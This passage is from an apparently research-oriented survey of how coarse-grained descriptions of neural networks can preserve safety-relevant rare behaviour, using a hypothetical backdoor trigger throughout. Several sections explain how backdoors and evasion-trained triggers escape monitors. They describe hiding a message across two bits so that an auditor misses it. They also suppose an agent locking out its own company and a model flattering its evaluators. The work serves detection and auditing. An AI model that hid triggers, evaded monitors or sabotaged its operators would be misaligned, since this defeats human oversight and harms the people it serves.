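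The method discards nearly all high-order detail and still predicts tail probabilities, which makes the result important for coarse-graining in general. However, the method needs the third-order cumulants. Extrapolating with a bell curve did worse, and most of its error came from ignoring cumulants of third order and higher.

Even slight lopsidedness can greatly change the probability of a rare event. Suppose a quantity has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant, which measures lopsidedness, of 0.1. The first correction to the bell curve for lopsidedness raises the probability of exceeding 3 from 0.135 to 0.194 percent. The same correction triples the probability of exceeding 5, and the next one adds more than the bell curve's original value. Far enough into the tail, a few cumulants are no longer enough to estimate the probability. In the tests, none of the methods clearly beat a guess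 of zero at the very lowest probabilities.

The estimates also vary smoothly with the weights, so a developer could train a network to reduce them. If the estimates are good, this could make a dangerous event less likely without producing it, even though ordinary training may never sample it. In a first demonstration, the researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16 without running any examples. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, and the test didn't involve a rare dangerous event.

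### Trained and adversarially chosen networks

Cumulant propagation has good guarantees only for wide, shallow networks with random weights and inputs from a known distribution. At width 256, its best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time was generally smaller, which the researchers attribute mostly to inefficient code.

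Trained networks are harder because training gives their weights structure that random weights lack. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part, but they don't yet have a method for doing this or for handling realistic inputs such as text, which no formula describes.

A backdoor could make the approximation fail. The invented trigger coordinate z is 1 on one input in a million and 0 otherwise. All its cumulants are about 10⁻⁶, but its standard deviation is only 0.001, and measured in those units the third cumulant is about 1,000 and the fourth about a million. Higher orders therefore become more important for a trigger, whereas they become less important in a wide random network, so a description that stops at the third order leaves out most of what makes z unusual.

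Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained or adversarially chosen networks will require information about how the weights were produced, such as a record of training or of the attacker's choices. The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed are a good reason to agree, because an efficient estimator that uses only the weights would give practically the same estimates for backdoored networks as for clean ones.

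## Which measures of relevance can be tied to safety?

A researcher must define a rare harmful output before estimating how often a model produces it. A coarse-graining scheme can use the same definition to rank details by their effect on that output instead of on average prediction. It can also treat inputs differently, by averaging over likely threats or over the worst cases, or by bounding the error on every input. The invented trigger coordinate z, which is 1 on one input in a million and 0 on the others, is a useful test for each approach.

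### Choosing an observable and an error budget

Greenspan and colleagues propose that a coarse-graining scheme should start from a set of features, a cutoff, and one or more observables with an error budget. The error budget is the largest change in each observable that the researcher will accept. The scheme should then produce a smaller set of features, ranked by their contribution to the observables, and a bound on the influence of everything else. An observable could be performance on a task, the reading of a probe for dangerous behavior, or a structural property of the activations.

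A simple score of this kind pushes the activations h along a direction v and records the largest change in the observable X:

r(v) = max |X(h + sv) − X(h)|

The maximum covers a set of test inputs and all steps s up to some size S. The researcher may drop v if r(v) is within the error budget. If X is 1 when the model misbehaves and 0 when it doesn't, z gets the highest possible score once S reaches 1. Moving each of the layer's 1,000 coordinates by 1, one at a time, takes only 1,000 runs on a single ordinary input to find z. The trigger's rarity doesn't matter, because the test sets z directly instead of waiting for an input that sets it.

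The search is this easy only because z has a coordinate to itself. If the researcher picks directions at random, a step of 1 typically changes z by about 0.03. If the misbehavior requires ten particular coordinates to be high at once, moving them one at a time does nothing, and there are about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten to try. The error budget also has to cover the discarded directions jointly. If X is a probability, a thousand directions that each change it by 0.001 could together change it by 1.

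The full scheme of Greenspan and colleagues is still a proposal, but parts of it resemble existing methods. One is the information bottleneck, in which Gordon and colleagues chose a short summary H of a region V for what it reveals about a distant environment. Let V be a layer's activations, and replace the environment with a safety variable S, such as whether the model misbehaves. The best summary then minimizes

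I(V; H) − β I(H; S)

A summary that contains only z has about 0.00002 bits of information about S, which is all the information there is about S. Storing z also takes only 0.00002 bits, so the bottleneck keeps it whenever β is greater than 1, however rare the trigger is.

The result depends heavily on how narrowly S is defined. Suppose S also covers a common failure that has a different cause and occurs on 1 percent of inputs. That failure has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so z now supplies less than 0.03 percent of the information about S, and a researcher who settles for keeping 99.9 percent of that information would drop z. Calculating the mutual information also requires examples that contain the trigger, because a sample without any would show no connection between z and S.

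### Dictionaries that take the output into account

Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives no extra weight to reconstructing the parts of an activation that affect the model's output. The SAEs in *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) use gradients in their activation function, which determines how strongly each latent fires. At a given dictionary size and sparsity, they explained more of the model's output than standard SAEs, and their latents were better at steering the model. Human reviewers found these latents about as easy to interpret as those of standard SAEs.

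Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use gradients to choose which latents to keep. Suppose a latent has activation a and direction w, and g is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation vector. The latent's score on one token is

|a (g · w)|

This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. For example, if a is 10 and g · w is 0.3, the estimated change is 3.

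They trained dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. After each round of training, they scored the more general latents, kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 percent of the total score, and trained a new dictionary around that core. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections. Dictionaries built around these latents did better than the originals on several standard tests.

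This method ties relevance to the output, but not to safety. Martin-Linares and Ling combine a latent's scores from many tokens by taking the 99th percentile, which is less sensitive to single outliers than the maximum. A latent for z would be active on only one token in a million, so its 99th percentile would be zero, and even a plain average would rank it higher.

Replacing the next-token loss with a safety observable would not fix this, because a, and therefore the score, is still zero on every input without the trigger. A researcher who has triggered inputs can score the latents on those alone. Even then, if the model is almost certain to misbehave, g may be close to zero for the latent that causes the behavior, just as the gradient vanishes for near-certain refusals.

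### Averaging over threats instead of typical inputs

A threat distribution q gives more weight to dangerous inputs than the ordinary distribution p does. How much worse can a coarse description do under q? Let e(x) be its error on input x, which is never negative, and let ε be the average error under p. If q makes no input more than R times as likely as p does, then

E_q[e] = Σ q(x) e(x) ≤ Σ R p(x) e(x) = Rε

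An average error of 10⁻⁶ can therefore rise to at most 10⁻³ under any threat distribution with R = 1,000. This guarantee holds even if no one knows which inputs have the errors.

An attacker who always sends the trigger raises its probability from one in a million to 1, so R is a million. Leaving out z causes an average error of 10⁻⁶ on ordinary inputs, so the bound Rε is 1, which allows the description to be wrong every time, as it is here. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.01 against this attacker, a researcher would need an average error below 10⁻⁸ on ordinary inputs. For yes-or-no errors, confirming that with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million random ordinary inputs with no errors. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary use, R is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

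Partial knowledge of the threat helps in proportion to how much more common it lets researchers make the dangerous inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a coding question contains a certain rare word, which is equally rare in every subject. Raising the share of coding questions from 1 to 50 percent makes the combination 50 times as common, so its frequency rises from one in a million to one in 20,000. The combination is still rare, but a dictionary is much more likely to include it.

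A researcher can also measure relevance under q directly, without relying on the bound. If half the prompts in q contain the trigger, the variance of z is 0.25, which is no longer negligible next to that of its neighbors. Researchers have already done this with networks. Guo and colleagues calculated Fisher information on harmful requests, Wei and colleagues used similar requests to find the weights behind refusal, and Antoun and colleagues got better trigger detectors by adding triggered examples to an SAE's training text. Threat weighting therefore works in practice when researchers have examples of the threat.

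### How a network responds to a shift in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use a second distribution in a different way. They ask how each part of a network would respond if its training data shifted slightly. To represent the shift, they mix a small share h of new data, with distribution q′, into the original distribution q:

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of some quantity φ changes as h increases from zero. Apart from a fixed scale factor, it equals

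χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L is the network's loss on the original data and L′ is its loss on the new data. The covariance is taken over many slightly altered copies of the network, in which alterations that raise L are less likely. To study one attention head, the researchers alter only that head's weights and let φ be the resulting rise in L. They can therefore estimate the response to new data without retraining the network.

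Since L′ is an average over the new data alone, the trigger's rarity in ordinary text doesn't enter the formula. If the new data consists of triggered prompts followed by the harmful response, a head that helps produce that response could have a large susceptibility even if the trigger normally occurs once in a billion prompts. But the researcher has to supply those prompts. The measure also describes how the weights would respond to different training data, not how the finished model would respond to an attacker's prompt.

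Baker and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They calculated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then computed the principal components of the results. In the second layer, the first component explained 99.14 percent of the variance and mostly reflected where words begin and end. The second component explained only 0.39 percent, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues sequences that occurred earlier in the text, from the other heads. Keeping only enough components to explain 99 percent of the variance would have discarded this separation, which appeared in all four independently trained networks.

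In *Patterning* (2026), reweighting a small language model's training data along the second principal component made the induction circuit form earlier or later. This is evidence that a component with very little variance can still indicate how to change what a network learns.

Neither experiment involved a backdoor or anything as rare as a trigger. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to 780,000 tokens in a model with 14 million parameters and finds responses to hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular fields. A trigger that occurs once in a million tokens would appear, on average, less than once in that many tokens. Baker and colleagues also warn that they don't fully understand how the sampler's settings affect the estimates, and that each component of the network needs its own set of altered copies.

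### Comparing a new input with trusted ones

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a related method that needs no examples of the threat. It starts with a small set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally. The method alters the weights slightly many times and records how the loss on each trusted input changes. It does the same for a new input, treating the model's own answer as the correct one. If the new answer relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that a different mechanism, such as a backdoor, produced the answer.

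This method reverses the order of importance that a Fisher cutoff uses. In the paper's approximate theory, a direction in weight space along which the trusted loss has curvature λ gets the weight

1 / (kλ + γ)

where k and γ are settings of the sampler. If both are 1, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 has a weight of about 0.001, while a perfectly flat direction has a weight of 1. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely mostly on flat directions if it leaves ordinary performance intact, and a toy model confirmed this. They accept that the separation is not clean in real networks.

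The tests on image classifiers used a score that rises when a defense stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy. A score of 0.5 means no net benefit, and 1 is perfect. When 5 percent of the training examples were poisoned, the best new method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven earlier defenses. When 0.1 percent were poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this decline may come from the attacks rather than the defense, because even a perfect defense can score only 0.7 against an attack that succeeds 40 percent of the time.

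The results for language models were stronger. The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 on every backdoor tested, in models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. On one backdoor, which activated when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, no detector based on activations scored above 0.77. The researchers trained another backdoor to evade such detectors, and their method still detected it perfectly.

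Like Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, the method could raise an alarm when somebody sends an unknown trigger, but it would not find the trigger in advance. It also does not produce a coarse description that an auditor could inspect. It takes much more computation than reading the activations once, and it needs inputs for which both the model's answers and its internal mechanisms are trustworthy.

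### Averaging over the worst cases

Tail weighting replaces the average over all inputs with the average over the worst share α of them. If leaving out some detail causes an error of 1 on a share p of inputs and no error elsewhere, this average is

T_α = min(1, p/α)

For z, p is 10⁻⁶, so the ordinary average is also 10⁻⁶. The worst thousandth of inputs contains all the triggered ones and 999 harmless inputs for each, so its average is 10⁻³. The worst millionth contains only triggered inputs, so its average is 1.

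The table compares z with a common detail whose omission causes an error of 0.01 on every input.

| How the errors are combined | Error from omitting z | Error from omitting the common detail |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all inputs | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average over the worst hundredth | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Average over the worst thousandth | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average over the worst millionth | 1 | 0.01 |

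The trigger ranks above the common detail only if α is below one in 10,000. Averaging the values beyond the 99th percentile, instead of using the percentile itself, at least gives the trigger a score above zero.

A limit on the tail average T_α, with α = 1/R, also limits the average error under every threat distribution that makes no input more than R times as likely as before. The worst such distribution makes the worst 1/R of inputs R times as likely and gives the rest no weight, so its average error is T_α. This means nobody has to specify a particular threat distribution. The limit can also be much tighter than Rε. For the common detail and R = 1,000, Rε is 10, while the tail average is still 0.01.

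The tilted loss with which Muhamed and colleagues reduced an SAE's largest errors is a smooth version of the same idea, so researchers have already tried tail weighting on networks. Applied to z, the tilted loss is

(1/t) ln [ 1 + 10⁻⁶ (eᵗ − 1) ]

which is about 0.000002 for t = 1, 0.31 for t = 20 and 0.86 for t = 100. Stronger tilting makes a rare error count for more, but it also makes the estimate depend on fewer and fewer inputs.

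That dependence is the main weakness of tail weighting. In a random sample of a million inputs, the worst millionth is a single input, and the sample may well contain no triggered input. Importance sampling and other methods for estimating rare outputs could estimate the tail with less computation, but only if they can find the trigger.

The choice of observable also matters. If e is the error in predicting the next token, harmless text that is hard to predict, such as telephone numbers, could displace a backdoor from the tail. Defining e as the change in a safety observable avoids this.

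### Bounding the error on every input

Control theory has a method of coarse-graining with a true worst-case guarantee. Balanced truncation simplifies systems whose state x changes over time in response to an input u and produces an output y:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Here A, B and C are matrices, and the system must be stable, meaning that its state dies away when the input stops. The method has four steps:

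1. Calculate the controllability matrix W_c = ∫ e^(At) BBᵀ e^(Aᵀt) dt, which measures how strongly inputs can excite each state.
2. Calculate the observability matrix W_o = ∫ e^(Aᵀt) CᵀC e^(At) dt, which measures how strongly each state affects later outputs.
3. Change coordinates so that both matrices become the same diagonal matrix. Its entries, in descending order, are the Hankel singular values σ₁, σ₂, … σₙ.
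4. Keep the r states with the largest values and drop the rest.

For any input, the size of the error in the output, measured as the square root of its total energy, is then at most

2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ)

times the size of the input. *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) credits this bound to Enns in 1984 and notes that it is exact when only one distinct singular value is dropped. No other model with r states can have a worst-case error below σᵣ₊₁, so when the values fall quickly, balanced truncation is close to the best possible. As *A Balanced Truncation Primer* points out, an engineer can choose the number of states from the largest error they can tolerate. This is the kind of error budget that Greenspan and colleagues want for networks.

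The ranking can differ from a ranking by variance, as in a simple system where each state has its own input and output and follows dx/dt = −x + bu and y = cx. A state's controllability is b²/2, which is proportional to its variance when the inputs are random noise of equal strength. Its Hankel singular value is bc/2, which also depends on c.

| State | b | c | Controllability | Hankel singular value | Worst-case error if dropped |
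|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Faint but influential | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Large but without much influence | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

A variance cutoff would drop the faint state, causing a thousand times more error than balanced truncation, which would drop the large state.

The bound contains no probabilities. The controllability matrix reflects what inputs can do to a state, regardless of how often they do it. If some input can set z to 1, and z affects the output as much as its neighbors do, then z has a Hankel singular value similar to theirs, even if that input occurs only once in a million cases. The engineer doesn't have to know the trigger but does need the system's complete equations, which have to be linear.

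### A flow in which faint patterns matter

Fluid mechanics gives an example of what a variance cutoff can miss. *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (Ilak and Rowley, 2007) simulates small disturbances in the flow between two parallel walls. These disturbances can grow a great deal before they die away, and this growth may help start turbulence. The paper's simulation of a local disturbance has 133,120 variables. The paper simplifies it both with principal components, which rank flow patterns by their energy, and with an approximate form of balanced truncation suited to very large systems.

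The first five principal components contained 99.72 percent of the energy, but a model with the first three failed to reproduce the growth. Adding the fourth to ninth made almost no difference. Adding the tenth, which had 0.025 percent of the energy, improved the model significantly, and a model with only components 1, 2, 3 and 10 did as well as one with the first ten. Adding the seventeenth, with 0.0074 percent, improved it further. By contrast, a balanced model with only three patterns captured the growth well, except at the very beginning.

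The three patterns in the balanced model were virtually the same as the first three principal components, but the two methods calculated each pattern's strength from the state of the flow differently. Principal components use the pattern itself, whereas balanced truncation uses a separate set of patterns that weight each part of the flow by its effect on later outputs. The coarse description can then register a faint disturbance strongly if the disturbance will soon grow, so how a method calculates the strengths sometimes matters more than which patterns it keeps.

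The balanced model also worked better when conditions changed. Ilak and Rowley raised the Reynolds number from 2,000 to 3,000, which made the fluid's viscosity weaker relative to its motion. A model with 17 principal components became unstable, while the balanced model with three patterns stayed close to the full simulation.

### What remains of the bound in a nonlinear system

Neural networks are not linear, and the worst-case bound doesn't automatically extend to them. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, developed a version for nonlinear systems that keeps the idea but weakens the guarantee. They replace the controllability matrix with W_x, which records how much the states vary on typical runs, and the observability matrix with W_g, which records how sensitive future outputs are to each state. If P is the projection that keeps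 the chosen directions and I is the identity matrix, the average squared error of the best prediction from the remaining coordinates is at most

C · Tr[ W_g (I − P) W_x (I − P)ᵀ ]

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and C is a constant. Roughly speaking, the formula multiplies the variance of each discarded direction by the output's sensitivity to it. The proof assumes that the states follow a bell curve.

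They tested the method on a simulated jet of fluid, reducing about 100,000 variables to 40. Principal components reconstructed the flow with the lowest error at nearly all times, but the model built on them missed the growth of a disturbance. The balanced model captured the early growth, though its later predictions were inaccurate. Further optimization starting from the balanced model reduced these later errors significantly. The principal components result is a reason to be cautious about judging an SAE by its reconstruction error.

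The average-based version would not reliably find the trigger. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever z is above 0.5. A tiny change in z has no effect on the output at z = 0 or z = 1, so the measured sensitivity and z's score are both zero. Yet dropping z causes an error on one input in a million. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because z doesn't follow a bell curve. If it did, with the same variance, 0.5 would be 500 standard deviations from the mean and the misbehavior would practically never happen.

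For networks, worst-case measures of relevance have so far come from verification instead, as in the image circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified. The guarantee holds for every input in the certified region, however rare, so it would cover the trigger if the region included it. A region containing all inputs would cover every trigger for the chosen observable, but the regions certified so far are only small neighborhoods.

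## Can any such measure cover dangers nobody has specified?

Even a guarantee that holds for every input covers only the observable someone chose. An auditor could prove that a model never helps with cyberattacks, and the model might still sabotage the company that runs it. Threat distributions have a similar limit, because someone has to decide which inputs to weight most heavily.

### No compression is safe for every observable

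This objection has a short proof:

1. A scheme that compresses a layer's activations h discards at least one direction v, which we can take to have length 1.
2. The projection v · h, which measures how far the activations extend along v, is itself an observable.
3. A change of size s along v changes this observable by s and leaves the coarse description as it was.
4. The tolerance ε for this observable therefore can't be smaller than the largest change that can occur along v.

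Even an arbitrarily small change along v can matter, because an observable that equals 1 when v · h is above some threshold and 0 otherwise can jump from 0 to 1. So every guarantee has to be limited to a class of observables, and it covers a catastrophe only if that class contains it. Greenspan and colleagues accept this limit, writing that a feature can be relevant for one class of behaviors and not for another.

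A class of observables can be defined by a shared property instead of a list of named harms. Suppose it contains every observable that changes by at most L per unit of distance in activation space, and the discarded part can change by at most S. Then that change can alter each observable by at most LS. With L = 2 and S = 0.01, the limit is 0.02, and it applies to infinitely many observables that nobody has thought of. The class excludes anything with a sharp threshold, such as which of two nearly tied tokens a model outputs.

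A class based on outputs is more useful for safety. If, for every input, a coarse description gives each possible set of outputs a probability within τ of the correct one, then it also gives the probability of any harm recognizable from the output to within τ, even if nobody has imagined that harm. This still allows real compression, because many directions may have no effect on later layers.

The difficulty remains, but it has moved from the harms to the inputs. A description that omits the trigger coordinate z is completely wrong whenever z = 1, so no τ below 1 can bound its error. Errors can also add up over a long response. If τ is 0.001 for each token, the bound reaches 1 after 1,000 tokens and no longer excludes anything.

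### Valid descriptions that hide different things

The same network may also have several valid coarse-grainings, each of which hides something different. Greenspan and colleagues give an example from physics. If a physicist removes some of the spins in a two-dimensional magnet and accounts exactly for their effects, the remaining spins interact over long distances. Cutting off these interactions makes the description manageable again, but the description no longer preserves the observables exactly. Greenspan and colleagues expect different choices of scale in networks to lead to different simplified descriptions, although some may agree in the end.

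An auditor who checks only one of six valid descriptions could miss information that another would reveal. Checking all six separately may not be enough either. Suppose a network hides a one-bit message in two places. It stores a random bit in the first place. In the second, it stores the same bit if the message is 0 and the opposite bit if the message is 1. A description that keeps only one of these bits contains no information about the message, because each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is. The auditor can read the message only by comparing the two bits.

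Greenspan and colleagues mention a related worry that models that reason in writing might hide information in tokens that look random. A summary of the text's meaning would lose that information.

### Do catastrophes need large-scale machinery?

One hopeful reply is that the discarded detail could not produce a catastrophe by itself. To take over a company's servers, a model would have to plan, write code, keep track of what its overseers know and recover from mistakes, perhaps over thousands of steps. A model uses these same capabilities for ordinary work, so most measures of relevance would rank them high. Most catastrophes might require this kind of sustained, coordinated effort, and a measure could then cover them without anyone having to list them.

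A monitor also has many chances to detect a long plan. If it has only a 1 percent chance of detecting each of 1,000 steps, independently, it misses every step about once in 23,000 attempts.

Greenspan and colleagues come close to this view. They hope that even a weak or conjectural separation of scales could limit how far dangerous large-scale behavior can be hidden in small-scale mechanisms. But they treat this limit as something to establish for a particular model and observable. They also define dangerous behavior as a significant violation of specified safety requirements, which someone still has to write.

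The reply can fail because of a single bit. Imagine an AI agent that looks after a company's servers, and suppose one bit inside it determines whose instructions it follows. If the bit is 0, the agent locks intruders out, and if it is 1, the agent locks the company out. Both jobs use the same machinery. A description that keeps the machinery and drops the bit that triggers each job explains very well how the agent would do either, but can't predict which one it will do.

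The reply is stronger once the bit has flipped, because locking out a company takes many visible steps. It is weakest for harms that take only one step, such as deleting the only backup or revealing a password, so it is a better argument for monitoring a model in use than for certifying it in advance.

### Information at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that only a limited amount of information about any system matters far away. The comparison is with the game of telephone, in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose a bit passes through a chain of steps, each of which flips it with probability 1 percent. The correlation between the original bit and the bit after n steps is

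(1 − 2 × 0.01)ⁿ = 0.98ⁿ

which is 0.13 after 100 steps and less than two billionths after 1,000. Over long distances, a single chain carries only what nearly every step copies almost perfectly. In a sealed, insulated box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules but conserve their number and total energy, so long-range predictions need little else.

This suggests a class of observables that doesn't depend on a list of harms. A catastrophe happens in the outside world, many steps away from the activations that cause it. A coarse description could be designed to keep whatever information from the activations reaches that far.

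Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make a related idea precise. They divide a system's observable variables into parts and look for a summary Λ with two properties:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the parts are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be determined from any chunk of the gas (redundancy), and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in a distant chunk (mediation). Wentworth and Lorell call a summary with both properties a natural latent. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about the parts of a system, and each has a summary that satisfies mediation. The first observer's summary is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever the second's is, if and only if the first's also satisfies redundancy. People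 and AI systems might therefore share some concepts even if they otherwise represent the world differently.

Natural latents don't always exist, however, and the theorem concerns variables that both observers already agree on. It doesn't choose the observables for them.

In the exact version of the theory, if a single bit decides the outcome and every later step copies it faithfully, the bit survives at a distance, so a summary that satisfies mediation must include it. In practice, as Wentworth and Lorell note, interesting natural latents are usually approximate, and the approximation measures errors as averages. Suppose two distant parts of a system both contain a copy of z but are otherwise independent given Λ. Leaving z out of Λ violates mediation by only the entropy of z, about 0.00002 bits, so any larger tolerance permits the omission.

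One of their own examples has a similar weakness. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two batches usually agree, so the majority side is nearly redundant. If every bias is equally likely, the batches disagree about 2 percent of the time, almost always when the bias is close to one half and a few flips, sometimes only one, can decide the majority.

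### Do coarse models predict better on new inputs?

Another defense of coarse models is that they often work better than detailed ones when conditions change. An ecologist may be able to forecast the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. Ilak and Rowley's three-pattern model of channel flow likewise worked better under changed conditions than a larger model did. If coarse models of neural networks generally had this advantage, they might be the best guide to situations nobody has tested.

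The evidence from networks is less encouraging, because most of the simplified models that Friedman and colleagues built matched the originals less closely on new kinds of input. Coarse forecasts are also limited in scope, and a single event can make them wrong. The ecologist's forecast, for example, may be good only until one seed introduces an invasive species.

A coarse fact is much safer to rely on when it is a hard limit. If a bank's software rejects every payment above $100, nothing inside an AI agent can make it pay $1,000 in a single payment. The limit holds for every trigger, and people can rely on it without understanding the network. But somebody had to think of payments as a danger, and without a second limit on the total, the agent could still make 10,000 payments of $100.

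### Using the discarded part as an alarm

A researcher can keep the discarded part and flag any input on which it is unusually active, rather than prove that the part is harmless. This requires examples of normal behavior but no list of harms. It is a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual processes inside a network. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the researcher Mark Xu, describes the hope as detecting bad behavior without knowing exactly what it looks like.

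Whether the alarm works depends on how much the discarded part normally varies. Suppose the discarded part has 100 independent directions, with values along each following a bell curve, and a trigger adds a signal of size 1 along a direction the researcher doesn't know. The alarm measures the squared length of the discarded part.

| Standard deviation in each direction | Typical length | Squared length on ordinary inputs | Average squared length with the trigger | Shift, in standard deviations |
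|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 ± 0.0014 | 1.01 | About 700 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 ± 14 | 101 | 0.07 |

The alarm is almost certain to catch the trigger when the discarded part is normally close to zero, but when the discarded part normally has length 10, the alarm's AUROC is about 0.52, barely better than chance. Knowing the direction of the signal would raise the AUROC to 0.76, but an auditor lacks that kind of information.

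The discarded part may have a large total length and still barely move along the direction the trigger uses. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing the movement along each direction by its normal spread. The coordinate z never moves on ordinary inputs, so the first input that sets it to 1 would stand out. An alarm can therefore work very well on the low-variance directions that a variance cutoff discards.

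### Results on language models

The research group EleutherAI tested anomaly detection on "quirky" language models. These models answered questions as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice" and used an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A simple detector distinguished the two modes with an average AUROC of 0.95.

That test may have been too easy, because a detector could succeed by recognizing the name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced each name with a set of 16. They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names and tested them on harder questions with names the detectors had not seen. The best detectors that used only trusted examples averaged about 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

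The averages combine tasks on which the detectors performed very differently. On Llama, the detectors' mean score was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each kind of arithmetic, but only 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment. Llama had learned to behave differently for Bob on both of those tasks, so there was a difference to detect. No detector worked on every model and task.

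An update from EleutherAI traced Llama's poor results partly to a smaller distance between its average activations in the two modes. Johnston and colleagues compared the square of this distance with the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when the ratio was below 1 percent. A signal of size 1 against a background of length 10 has a ratio of exactly 1 percent.

Using an SAE didn't help. One detector counted the SAE latents that fired on a new input but had never fired on trusted ones. On Llama it averaged 0.74, the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, and the two detectors succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks.

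Keenan and colleagues included a detector that is close to an alarm on the discarded detail. It compresses activations with an autoencoder and flags inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. They tested it on backdoors in a model with 2 billion parameters.

| Backdoor | AUROC of the reconstruction alarm |
|---|---|
| Simple trigger, after 1,024 training examples | 0.54 |
| Simple trigger, after 4,096 training examples | 0.96 |
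| Biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.45 |
| Backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.37 |

A score of 0.37 means that triggered inputs usually looked more normal than clean ones. An attacker who expects the alarm can train the model so that activity in the discarded part doesn't set it off.

Their own method, which compares losses instead of activations, detected all of these backdoors almost perfectly. Their toy model, with about 12,500 weights, shows how far a backdoor can spread into flat directions. The 208 directions with the highest curvature captured 90 percent of the squared gradient for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to capture the same share for triggered images.

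### Strange inputs and dangerous ones

In early tests, Keenan and colleagues' method also separated adversarial images from clean ones and distinguished two backdoors in the same language model, without anyone having to specify these anomalies in advance. But it also flagged pictures of house numbers shown to an image classifier that had not been trained to recognize them. Such pictures are unfamiliar but not dangerous, so a person or another system still has to judge what each alarm means.

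The method could raise too many alarms. At one of the thresholds Keenan and colleagues suggest, it would flag 5 percent of trusted inputs, or about 50,000 in every million. They propose first running a detector that needs less compute, then using their own method to check what it flags.

An alarm also depends on the trusted examples it uses to define normal behavior. Detection weakened only gradually when up to 5 percent of those examples contained the trigger. A danger present in all of them would be much harder to detect. If a model always tells its evaluators what they want to hear, it does so in the trusted examples too, and the alarm will treat the habit as normal.
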